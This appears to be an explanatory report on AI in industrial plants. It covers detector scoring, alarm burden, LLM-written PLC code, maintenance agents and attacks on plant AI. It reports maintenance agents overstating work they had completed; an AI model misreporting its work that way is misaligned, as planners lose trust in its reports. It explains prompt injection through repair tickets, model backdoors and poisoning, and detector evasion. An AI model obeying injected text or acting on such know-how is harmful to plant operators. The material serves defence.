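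F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For years, many researchers altered a detector's output before calculating F1. Under this "point adjustment", a detector that flags a single reading during an event gets credit for every reading in it. This is partly reasonable because an operator needs only one warning about a burst pipe. But one lucky flag can count as hundreds of correct readings, while each false alarm still counts as only one mistake.

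Consider a detector that ignores the plant and flags one reading in a hundred at random. SWaT's test data contain about 395,000 normal readings, so it raises roughly 4,000 false alarms. It also hits nearly every attack at least once, because even a five-minute attack contains 300 readings. Point adjustment then credits it with almost all of the 54,600 attacked readings:

precision ≈ 54,600 ÷ (54,600 + 4,000) ≈ 0.93

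recall ≈ 1

F1 ≈ 0.96

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) reports results for random anomaly scores on the SWaT dataset. With point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969, comparable to a leading method. Without it, they reached 0.216, the same F1 as a detector that flags every reading, which has 12.1% precision and perfect recall.

In the same study, an untrained neural network performed about as well as published methods, even without point adjustment. The high scores in earlier papers may therefore have little to do with what the models had learned.

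The adjustment also inflates the scores of detectors that have some skill. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the alarms.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kim and colleagues credit a detector with a whole event only if it flags at least a set percentage of that event. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another fix that requires the detector to flag one of the first few readings, which also rewards early warning. When one warning per event is enough, the paper recommends a composite score that measures recall by event but precision by reading, so that detecting a long event no longer hides false alarms.

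*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacements on 250 recordings from a public archive, each with one anomaly. Lyu generated alarms without any information about where the anomaly was, then counted how often they scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The table shows the results for one random attempt, the best of 10, and the best of 41.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
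|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards alarms close in time to an event) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point adjustment only if half the event is flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

*Volume Under the Surface* (Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two VUS measures. Both average over all alarm thresholds and tolerate small errors in timing. The ROC version is based on the chance that an abnormal reading gets a higher score than a normal one. For random scores that chance averages 50%, but with only one anomaly per recording it varies widely from run to run, so the best of many runs can look excellent. The PR version is based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For random alarms, precision is about equal to the share of time that is anomalous, which was 0.34% in the median recording, and repeating the run barely changes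 it.

The replacements therefore work if researchers report a single run. Many papers try several random starting points and publish the best result. Lyu recommends that authors state the number of attempts and prefer measures based on precision. The study's six benchmarks did not include SWaT, so the exact percentages may not apply to it.

Work from the past year or so is more careful but has no common standard. *SRLR* (2025) reports results with and without point adjustment. In its tests on a simulated power-grid controller, the adjustment made little difference, raising one weak detector's F1 from 0.336 to 0.354, so how much it inflates scores depends heavily on the data. *PhaseNet++* (2026) does not use the adjustment on SWaT and sets its threshold from normal data alone, so the attack labels can't influence the threshold.

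*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for luck by subtracting the score expected from a random detector:

adjusted score = (score − random score) ÷ (perfect score − random score)

If random alarms average 0.68 on some measure and a detector gets 0.84, its adjusted score is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Better scoring has not yet produced a ranking that buyers can use. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that it is still unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

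### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can pass all these tests and still raise mostly false alarms in a working plant, because real faults are rare. Suppose software checks a pump once a minute, detects 99% of abnormal readings and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones. If the pump has one 60-minute fault a year, the software will correctly flag about 59 readings that year and wrongly flag about 526, so about 90% of its alarms will be false.

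A year has 525,600 minutes, of which 525,540 are normal:

false alarms = 0.001 × 525,540 ≈ 526

true alarms = 0.99 × 60 ≈ 59

share of alarms that are real = 59 ÷ (59 + 526) ≈ 10%

On SWaT's test data, where 12% of readings come from attacks, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 99%. Precision is lower in the plant only because real events are far rarer there.

Even the 10% figure overstates how often an operator sees a real fault, because all 59 true alarms belong to the same one. The operator sees one real episode in the year and about ten false alarms every week. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 normal readings to about one in 8,800.

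False alarms increase with the size of the plant, and two hundred pumps with the same detector would produce about 288 a day. Some published thresholds would produce even more per detector. *PhaseNet++* sets its alarm level at the 99th percentile of scores from normal operation, so about 1% of normal data will trigger it. At one score a minute, a single detector would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

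Waiting for three flagged readings in a row before raising an alarm filters out brief noise, but it does not prevent longer false alarms and it delays the response to a fast fault. If errors were independent, this rule would almost eliminate false alarms and still detect a fault within minutes. In practice, errors tend to come in runs, because a stuck sensor keeps giving the same wrong reading and a harmless change such as a cleaning cycle can look abnormal for an hour.

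CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives before relying on it. Operators can't make this comparison from a supplier's accuracy figure unless they also know their own plant's fault rate. Our pump detector is right about 99.9% of the time, but faults are so rare that a detector that never raised an alarm would be about as accurate.

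### Alarm burden, missed faults and savings in practice

Alarm overload predates AI. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The case shows what can happen when alarms arrive faster than people can judge them. CISA and its partners warn in guidance that false alarms from AI can distract operators in the same way and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns. Companies that sell monitoring products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance, and the warning is more credible because it goes against their commercial interest.

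If a technician needs half an hour to check each alarm from the example pump, the 526 false alarms take up 263 hours a year, or about seven working weeks. Avoiding one breakdown could justify that time on a large turbine, but hardly on a small pump with a spare beside it.

Missed faults are harder to count because, in a plant, they become visible only when the machine breaks down, and staff may not go back to check whether the software should have caught them. In 2020, Turrin and colleagues noted that leading detectors on the public industrial datasets rarely caught more than 70% of abnormal readings (their recall). The figure is independent, but it comes from staged attacks, and a detector can miss some readings without missing the whole event.

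It can be hard to tell whether an alarm prevented a failure. When technicians replace a bearing after an alarm, the supplier can record an avoided failure, but the bearing might have lasted another three years. CISA and its partners name premature replacement as the main risk in their worked example, a system meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. If the plant keeps the removed part, inspecting it would often show whether it was close to failing.

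Estimates of the savings from predictive maintenance depend heavily on what it is compared with. A 2010 maintenance guide from the US Department of Energy, citing independent surveys, put the typical saving at 25% to 30% of maintenance costs. It gave only 8% to 12% when the alternative was regular preventive servicing. Both figures predate current AI and cover simpler methods such as routine vibration checks and oil analysis, so they don't measure what a learned model adds.

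In the fictional generator example, the 25% reduction in downtime and 15% reduction in maintenance costs are targets that the operator sets before buying the system, not measured results. Vendors' figures often compare a plant before and after installation. This can exaggerate the benefit, because a company tends to buy monitoring after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. A fairer trial would monitor a random half of a group of similar machines, maintain the rest as before, and count breakdowns, inspections and replaced parts in both halves.

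## Language models and AI agents in plant engineering and operations

Plants use language models for three main jobs, which differ most in who checks the result. Assistants answer operators' questions from manuals and records, coding tools write programs for PLCs, and agents query data, open work orders or change settings.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
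| Answering operators | A question, plus passages from manuals, procedures and past work orders | An answer in ordinary words | Usually only the operator who asked |
| Writing PLC code | A written requirement, a list of signals, existing programs | A new or changed program | Software tools, then an engineer |
| Running an agent | A request, plus access to data and tools | A finding, a work order or a new setting | A planner for a work order, possibly nobody for a setting |

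An operator assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. If an operator asks why a pump's seal keeps leaking, the software searches for passages close in meaning to the question and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes assistants that draw on maintenance manuals and past work orders, sometimes with augmented reality to guide a technician remotely.

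An operator may have little time to check an AI assistant's answer. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid assistant that recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which a hurried operator accepts because it looks like normal procedure. In their scenario, an attacker has tampered with the assistant's sources, but an outdated manual could have the same effect. They also warn of "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. If a technician pastes an alarm message into a public chatbot, the plant has no record of the advice.

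### Fabricated and inconsistent answers

A language model builds an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, without a step that checks whether the result is true. If the manual doesn't give the tightening torque for a seal, the model may still write "45 newton metres", because manuals often contain such figures. Retrieving pages from the manual reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the search may return the page for a similar pump. An operator can catch that mistake quickly if the assistant shows the retrieved page beside the answer.

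Sometimes the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that asks an agent to forecast a chiller's energy use. The records show zero power on the preceding days because the chiller was off, so the agent should report that it can't make a forecast rather than invent a weekly figure.

Developers can turn off most of the deliberate randomness in a model's answers, but Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *PHMForge* that the hosting service can still introduce variation. They therefore also count how often an agent solves the same task in all three runs. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would solve only about 51% of tasks all three times if its errors were independent (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The real figure is usually higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

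A language model's inconsistency matters less when it writes PLC code than when it runs as a live agent. Two requests may produce two different programs, but once an engineer has installed one, the PLC runs it the same way on every cycle.

### From a written requirement to PLC code

Suppose an engineer at the water works gives a model this requirement: "The pump starts when the operator presses Start and runs until the operator presses Stop. It must never run while the inlet valve is closed." The second sentence describes an interlock, a rule that blocks a dangerous combination of states. Without water, the pump would overheat.

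The model also needs the names and meanings of the plant's signals. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) gave their coding assistant the signal list, labels and existing programs of a small sorting machine. They still had to explain the machine's layout, such as where its magazines were and which way the belt ran, because the lists didn't contain it.

The model might return the following program in Structured Text, a common PLC language:

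```
IF Stop OR NOT ValveOpen THEN
    Pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
IF Start THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The compiler translates the program into instructions for the PLC and checks its grammar, names and data types. This program passes those checks but is unsafe. The PLC works through the lines in order and sends the final value of `Pump` to the motor at the end of the cycle. If the operator presses Start while the valve is closed, the first rule switches the pump off and the second switches it back on. The pump then runs dry until the operator releases the button. Swapping the two rules fixes the fault, because the rule that switches the pump off then runs last.

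A model checker is software that searches through possible inputs for a case that breaks a stated property. Here the property is that the pump is off or the valve is open at the end of every cycle. The checker would quickly find that this fails when Start is pressed while the valve is closed. After the swap, it could prove that no case breaks the property.

Some checkers look only a fixed number of cycles ahead, so they cannot prove that a program is safe for all future cycles. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) points out that the main engine in PLCverif, a widely used tool, has this limit. A method called induction can prove safety for all cycles by showing that the first few are safe and that a run of safe cycles always leads to another safe one. The difference can matter even for a textbook program. In its tests of a related tool, *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes an interlock for a motor that runs forwards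 and in reverse. The interlock was labelled faulty, and a search of 20 cycles was inconclusive, but it is safe on a PLC.

Programs with timers are harder to verify. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a model checker on 32 generated programs with timers, and it neither proved nor disproved any of the programs' 174 properties. Real pump programs often use timers, for example to let a valve open fully before the motor starts.

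Simulation can expose timing faults by running the program against a model of the equipment, which sends back sensor readings. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the part. A pump program has the same fault if it allows ten seconds for a valve that sometimes needs fifteen.

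The engineer's review comes last and has to check the assumptions the tools rely on. If `ValveOpen` only means that the PLC has commanded the valve to open, the proof still holds, but the pump can run dry if the valve is stuck closed. The tools can't detect this if the property and the simulation are both based on the same misunderstanding.

Kim and colleagues found that an AI workflow called Agents4PLC wrote both a program for handing over a part and the properties used to check it. Both required the gripper to hold the part until the receiver confirmed that it had it, but the receiver could confirm only after the gripper let go. The program passed the checks, but it would have left the machine waiting forever.

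### How well models write PLC code

Early systems combined several of these steps. According to Kersting and Benndorf, LLM4PLC (2024) raised the success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72% by feeding compiler and checker errors back to the model, with a person guiding it. Agents4PLC, using GPT-4o, later reached 68% on easy tasks and 42% on medium ones, in a set of only 23 tasks.

Three larger benchmarks from 2026 include results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every cycle, or scan. Tu and colleagues test separate blocks with a model checker, then run sections of larger plant programs to test them. Kim and colleagues simulate the machine and check whether it completes its job. The table shows GPT-5.5's results in that order.

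| Task | Number of tasks | Measure | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small programs | 301 | All outputs match the reference on every scan | 84.4% |
| Separate blocks | 117 | At least 80% of properties proved | 71.8% alone, 82.1% with tools |
| Sections of a plant program | 65 | Average match with reference outputs | 65.4 out of 100, with tools |
| Simulated machine, easy | 30 | Job completed in time | 84.0% |
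| Simulated machine, medium | 40 | Job completed in time | 84.1% |
| Simulated machine, hard | 30 | Job completed in time | 24.5% |

The hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment, such as two machines using one conveyor. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed about 97% of the easy tasks but 14% of the hard ones. Good results on simple programs are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle coordination, which is much of the work in a real plant.

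Models also do worse on tasks that need longer programs. Chen and colleagues tested eight models and found that 87% of the generated programs worked when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% did when it had more than 80. Half of their tasks had reference programs of 29 lines or fewer, so the overall scores probably overstate performance on plant code.

Compiling was a weak test of correctness throughout. Across all models and baseline methods, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly, so about one in seven compiled programs was wrong. Some faults lasted only a few scans. Checking every fifth scan missed 34 of the 157 failures, and checking only the last scan missed 98. About 10% of these failures were reset or priority errors, the kind found in the pump program.

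Tu and colleagues describe a refinery task in which the program had to apply a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. An early version compiled but applied 2,500 in both cases. A test that forced low flow revealed the error, and the agent corrected it.

The measures also have flaws. A block passes if 80% of its properties are proved, so a block with five properties can pass with its interlock unproved. A property that the checker can neither prove nor disprove counts against the program even if the code is correct. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated machines with measurements from real ones.

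Most of the progress since 2024 seems to come from better models. GPT-4o completed about 9% of the easy machine cases, while GPT-5.5 completed 84% of them. The benefit of adding a workflow is less clear. Tu and colleagues, who work mainly for Midea and KUKA, report that their SemaPLC system improved every model they tried. Kim and colleagues tested adapted versions of SemaPLC and three other workflows with GPT-5.5 and found no consistent gain. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC around GPT-4o, it passed 46% of tasks, compared with 73% for GPT-4o alone. Neither Kim's group nor Chen's ran SemaPLC in its original setting, and Chen's group was testing its own rival method. That method generates five programs, repairs those that don't compile and picks one using tests written by the same model. It raised the average pass rate from 75% to 83%.

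None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the leading model families of late 2026, and other published PLC tests of them are hard to find. These models would probably score higher than the models tested, but the results don't show whether they have closed the gap on hard tasks.

### Agents that work with maintenance records

Maintenance agents have to find the right records, run calculations and sometimes propose a repair. Patel and colleagues built 141 such tasks around four chillers and two air-handling units, using 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders. The best model in their first comparison, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Two smaller models did well on sensor questions, but one completed only 2 of the 36 work-order tasks and the other only 7.

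An automated review of about 881 runs found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. This is worse than an open failure, because a planner who is wrongly told that an inspection has been scheduled has no reason to schedule one. When the developers let the specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification, one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures are concentrated in counting across documents, combining sources and tracing how equipment is connected. A question such as "How many pumps fed by this substation failed twice last year?" requires all three.

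Li and colleagues tested newer models on 99 tasks about engines, bearings, motors and batteries. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%. Both models predate the current generation. Many errors came from using the right tools in the wrong order.

Without the specialised calculation tools, Opus 4.6's score fell to 25%. In a separate test with five battery tasks, the agent predicted remaining life correctly on all three runs of every task when it could run the calculations. When it could only search text containing equivalent evidence, it was correct on all three runs of only one task. Five tasks are very few, but the result makes sense because remaining life has to be calculated from measurements.

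An agent that performs well on one type of equipment may not perform well on another. One agent completed 84% of tasks on familiar machines but only 43% when it moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. A plant that buys an agent because of its results with pumps would need to test it again on compressors.

### Why permissions matter more than average accuracy

Li and colleagues write that industrial studies typically cite about 85% accuracy as the level for unsupervised work. A single threshold makes little sense because it ignores what happens when the agent is wrong. A rough estimate of the harm is:

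expected harm per day = actions per day × share that are wrong × share nobody catches × damage per uncaught error

Suppose one agent changes 50 setpoints a day, gets 99% of them right, and nobody checks them. It makes one wrong change every two days, and one of those could overflow a tank. Another agent drafts 50 work orders a day and gets only 80% right, but a planner catches nine out of ten errors, which leaves one unnecessary job a day. Most plants should prefer the second agent, even though it makes twenty times as many mistakes.

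Permissions limit the worst an agent can do, which a high average accuracy on past tasks does not. An agent that can only read data cannot open a valve, even if it makes a mistake or an attacker uses prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads. Read-only access still carries risk because a person may act on a wrong answer. For example, a work order for the wrong pump can take a healthy machine out of service.

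Kersting and Benndorf divide their coding assistant's access into four levels: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and installing it on the PLC. The engineer starts each compilation and confirms each installation. They have shown this on one small machine and have not yet measured how well it works.

Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach, bounded deployment, which limits an agent's authority and connections and keeps a way to undo its actions. CISA and its partners prefer systems that send selected data out of the plant network, so that the AI needs no standing access to that network. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If an agent uses an engineer's account, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent or the engineer changed a setting. Human approval adds protection only if the person has the time and information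 to refuse.

### Safety decisions and the case for wider use

The nine agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and because fabricated answers could mislead operators. They issued this guidance in December 2025, before several of the models in these benchmarks came out.

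The main argument for wider use is that it saves labour, as staff shortages already lead many plants to use AI or automation. Tu and colleagues report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by 45% on average across several internal projects, where a typical custom job takes one person about a month. They quote an engineer who finished the code for an urgent order in one day, but the team had not yet tried that code on site, so the example shows only how fast it was written. Kersting and Benndorf cite a larger saving, 94% to 96% of engineering effort, for Spec2Control, a system that builds control diagrams from written descriptions using ABB's libraries.

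Spec2Control also got 98.6% of connections right. If errors were independent, only about a quarter of diagrams with 100 connections would have them all right (0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24). Finding the one or two wrong connections takes time, which should be subtracted from any claimed saving.

The results support the agencies' position on unsupervised safety decisions. In the hard simulated tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of runs that controlled motion and 32% of runs that handled materials. Some programs completed the job but broke a rule while doing it. These were first drafts, written without tools or feedback, so they don't show what an engineer would finally install. The PLC benchmarks also don't include a pass rate for engineers' own first drafts, so it's hard to say whether the models are worse than people.

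The case for supervised use is stronger. Li and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 scored 90% on questions about safety rules and policy, compared with 94% for human experts. Its main error was looking up the wrong threshold, which a person can catch if the assistant shows its source. Patel and colleagues found near-perfect results on 42 tasks from a working deployment, but a completion rate of only 27% on 15 tasks about train compressors. A narrow assistant that staff have tested on their own equipment can be useful well before a general one is reliable.

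The guidance is less clear about safety code that a language model writes and an engineer installs. The model makes no decisions while the plant is running, but the code it wrote months earlier may determine which of two rules is applied last. An engineer can check the six-line pump program by writing the required property independently and using a model checker to prove that the program satisfies it. Language models are much less reliable at writing programs with timers and several machines sharing equipment, and the model checker may not reach a result for such programs.

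## Attacks on AI in a plant, and attacks carried out with AI

Once AI recommends or writes a setpoint, an attacker can change that setpoint by deceiving the AI, without breaking into the controller that holds it. Attackers can also use AI to find and take over controllers, whether or not those controllers contain AI. Most of the evidence on deceiving a plant's AI comes from testbeds and recorded data, while the evidence on attackers using AI is newer and includes real intrusions.

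Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) sorts these attacks by learning method, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This draft taxonomy, which came out on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December, concentrates on AI agents. For a plant, it is most practical to sort attacks by point of entry, because that determines who could carry them out.

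| Point of entry | What the attacker must reach | When the AI goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor values | A sensor, a PLC or the network that carries the readings | While the readings are false |
| Retraining data | The same readings, or the database that stores them, often for weeks | After the next retraining |
| Model or update | The supplier, a public model library or the update channel | When a trigger chosen by the attacker appears |
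| Documents and messages | Any text the language model will read, such as a repair ticket | When the model reads it |

### False sensor values

An attacker who can change sensor readings can mislead the AI without having access to it. Researchers call this evasion when the aim is to make a trained model give a wrong answer, such as "normal" during an attack.

The controller adjusts the pump until the level in the hilltop tank reads 4.0 metres. If an attacker makes the sensor read one metre low, the controller raises the true level to 5.0 metres while the operator's screen shows 4.0. The pump and the PLC are working correctly. A learned controller that relied on the same sensor would make the same mistake.

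The plant's physics limits this attack in two ways. The tank has a floor area of 500 square metres, so an extra metre of water is 500 cubic metres. If the pump can deliver at most 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, filling that metre takes five hours. Meanwhile, the flow meters give the attack away:

expected rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area = 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 metres per hour

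The level sensor shows no rise. To hide the mismatch, the attacker must also falsify a flow meter by 100 cubic metres an hour. The false flow reading may then conflict with the pump's electricity use or the pressure in the pipe, so keeping the false readings consistent can require access to many instruments.

But an attacker can also use the plant's physics. The equations that connect the readings are in textbooks, and someone who knows the plant's dimensions can use them to calculate a complete set of consistent false readings. Slow processes and noisy sensors hide gradual changes. The attacker doesn't need to operate the pump, because the controller does it in response to the false level reading.

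### The false-data result of 2009

Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so software estimates the grid's electrical state from many meters. It then checks how well the readings fit that estimate and rejects data that fit badly. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), by Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter, shows how an attacker can change the estimate without making the fit any worse.

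The estimator assumes that

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, H is a table of numbers describing how each reading depends on the state, and e is measurement error. Least squares picks the estimate x̂ that makes the squared mismatches as small as possible in total:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

residual = z − Hx̂

Suppose there are two meters and one unknown, with H = (1, 2) written as a column. The first meter reads the unknown quantity and the second reads twice that quantity. With readings z = (10, 20):

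x̂ = (1 × 10 + 2 × 20) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 50 ÷ 5 = 10

residual = (10, 20) − (10, 20) = (0, 0)

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c = 3 adds a = Hc = (3, 6) to the readings, which become (13, 26):

x̂ = (1 × 13 + 2 × 26) ÷ 5 = 65 ÷ 5 = 13

residual = (13, 26) − (13, 26) = (0, 0)

The estimate is wrong by 3 and the fit is still perfect. The same cancellation works for any H and c:

new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

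new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Measurement error doesn't help the defender detect the attack. If the readings before the attack are (10.2, 19.9), the estimate is 10 and the residual is (0.2, −0.1). After the attack, the estimate is 13, but the residual is still (0.2, −0.1).

A careless attacker who adds 3 to only the first meter would produce readings of (13, 20), an estimate of 10.6 and a residual of (2.4, −1.2). Errors are usually around 0.2, so the software would flag this immediately. An attack goes undetected when the false values have the pattern that a real change in the grid would produce.

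The attacker therefore needs to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and equipment, and must be able to change every meter where Hc isn't zero. With m meters and n unknowns, control of any m − n + 1 meters is enough. The attacker chooses the n numbers in c, and each meter they can't change adds one condition, that its entry in Hc be zero. With only n − 1 such meters, some non-zero c meets every condition. For a grid with 1,000 meters and 600 unknowns, any 401 meters would be enough. Far fewer can be enough, because each unknown affects only the meters near it.

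The operator can block this kind of attack by securing n meters whose readings are enough to determine the whole state, because the only c that leaves those readings unchanged is zero. In the example, securing either meter would stop the attack.

Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the method in simulations of standard grids with up to 300 nodes, using the linear equations above. The full equations of an alternating-current grid are nonlinear, so an attacker would also need to know the state of the grid at the time, and errors in that knowledge would show up in the residual.

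### How learned detectors respond, and how attackers evade them

A learned detector can catch the attack in the example because it also checks how readings change over time. The state jumps from 10 to 13 between two readings, and a model trained only on slow changes would flag the jump even though each set of readings is consistent.

An attacker can often avoid detection by changing a reading slowly. With k = 0.25 and h = 25, the cumulative-sum test described earlier took about 97 seconds on average to detect a false water-level reading that fell by 0.5 millimetres a second. At 0.1 millimetres a second, the false trend is smaller than the allowance the test subtracts at every step, so the average time to an alarm rises to about 16 hours. At that rate, an attacker could put the reading out by a metre in under three hours, and would avoid an alarm about five times in six.

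Lowering k would catch slower attacks but cause more false alarms. A better remedy is a second check that doesn't depend on the previous reading, such as comparing the level with all the water that has entered and left since the last manual measurement. This comparison reveals the missing metre however slowly the attacker introduced it, unless the flow meter readings are false too.

Alessandro Erba, Riccardo Taormina and colleagues tested evasion of anomaly detectors on data from water networks in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020). On the WADI dataset, changing 4 of 82 sensor values cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. They used one method for an attacker who knows the detector and another for one who doesn't, and also demonstrated the attacks live on an industrial testbed.

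The same study found that replaying old sensor readings, a well-known trick, works badly when the attacker has only partial access. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, used this trick to show operators normal readings while it sabotaged the machines. Against learned detectors, replay raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the values, because the replayed readings no longer matched those from the untouched sensors. Monitoring many sensors therefore makes crude deception harder, but an attacker can still defeat the detector with carefully calculated changes to a few of them.

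These detectors are now several years old, and newer ones are more elaborate. But researchers still commonly test detectors on the attacks that iTrust recorded at the SWaT plant in 2015, before any of these detectors existed, so the attacks were not designed to evade them. A high score on SWaT therefore gives little reason to expect a detector to withstand an attacker who has studied it.

### Poisoned retraining data

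Engineers retrain models because plant behavior changes over time. In a poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this retraining to make the model treat false readings as normal. This usually requires the same access as changing sensor values, but for much longer, unless the attacker can edit the stored records directly.

Suppose the level detector's residual has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres in normal operation. The alarm goes off beyond three standard deviations, or 6 centimetres, and engineers retrain the model every week on the previous week's data. An attacker lowers the reading by one more centimetre each week. This raises the share of readings that trigger an alarm from 0.27% to about 0.64%, which operators may put down to noise. Each retraining then builds the latest shift into the model's predictions. After 30 weeks the sensor reads 30 centimetres low, but the share of readings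 that trigger an alarm is still about 0.64%.

If the engineers retrain on a full year of data instead, an attacker who wants to remain just as hard to detect can shift the reading by only about 2 centimetres a year, so reaching 30 centimetres would take about 15 years. But the model would also be slow to adapt to real changes in the plant, which were the reason for retraining it. Plants can avoid part of this conflict by checking each new model against a fixed set of trusted records and by measuring the tank by hand from time to time.

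In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), Moshe Kravchik, Luca Demetrio and colleagues used artificial data and recordings from a real testbed to show that poisoning works against neural-network detectors. They found it harder in a simulated chemical plant with active controllers. A controller reacts to a false reading by adjusting the process, which changes the other readings and can disrupt the attack. This protection comes from the plant's physical response, so tests on a fixed recording can't show it.

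### A tampered model or update

An attacker who can't get into a plant directly may be able to attack it through a supplier. Thapa and colleagues define an AI system's supply chain as everything needed to build and run it, including training data, model files, software libraries, cloud services and update channels. They warn that tampering at one of these points can affect many otherwise unrelated organisations. For example, if two hundred waterworks installed the same tampered update, all of them would have the same hidden fault.

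A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally until a particular input appears. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a road-sign recognition model that read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a certain sticker. The backdoor survived when they retrained the model for another task, and the trigger reduced the new model's accuracy by 25% on average. A plant that adapts a supplier's model to its own pumps therefore can't assume that retraining will remove a backdoor.

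Language models can also be poisoned through their training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding only 250 documents to the training data. About the same number was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on more than 20 times as much text. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so the result is weak evidence of how many documents a subtler one would need.

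Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor. If the trigger occurs by chance in one reading in a million, a test on 100,000 readings has about a 90% chance of not including it. A digital signature confirms that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it, but it gives no protection if the attacker got into the supplier's systems before then.

No widely known incident involves a backdoored model in a plant. This is only weak reassurance, because a successfully backdoored model would look normal until someone used the backdoor.

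### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection needs the least access. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. If a repair ticket contains an instruction to mark all pressure alarms as resolved, a person would find it odd, but an agent that summarises tickets may carry it out. The attacker might be a contractor who can file tickets, or a stranger who can send a document to the purchasing department. Logs can also carry injected instructions, because some of their contents, such as device names, can come from outside.

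An attacker can also plant false information that contains no instructions. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues added five misleading texts per question to a collection of millions, and the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The questions were general knowledge, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. But a better model doesn't solve the problem, because a plant's assistant is supposed to rely on the plant's manuals.

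Developers have added filters and special training since then. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapting their attacks to each one. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although their developers had usually reported failure rates near zero. Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts isn't enough for an agent that reads any text it receives. If an attacker can submit 100 different texts and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

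An August 2026 paper by Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, uses the hypothetical grid assistant described earlier to show how such an attack could spread. The assistant reads manuals, tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories. In this scenario, an attacker corrupts one of these sources, or a model update, while the grid is under strain.

Once the operator accepts the unsafe advice, protection settings or assumptions about power supply may be wrong, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other software reuses the same false information, which slows down the people trying to contain the problem. The attacker can cause all of this without taking over a breaker or a relay.

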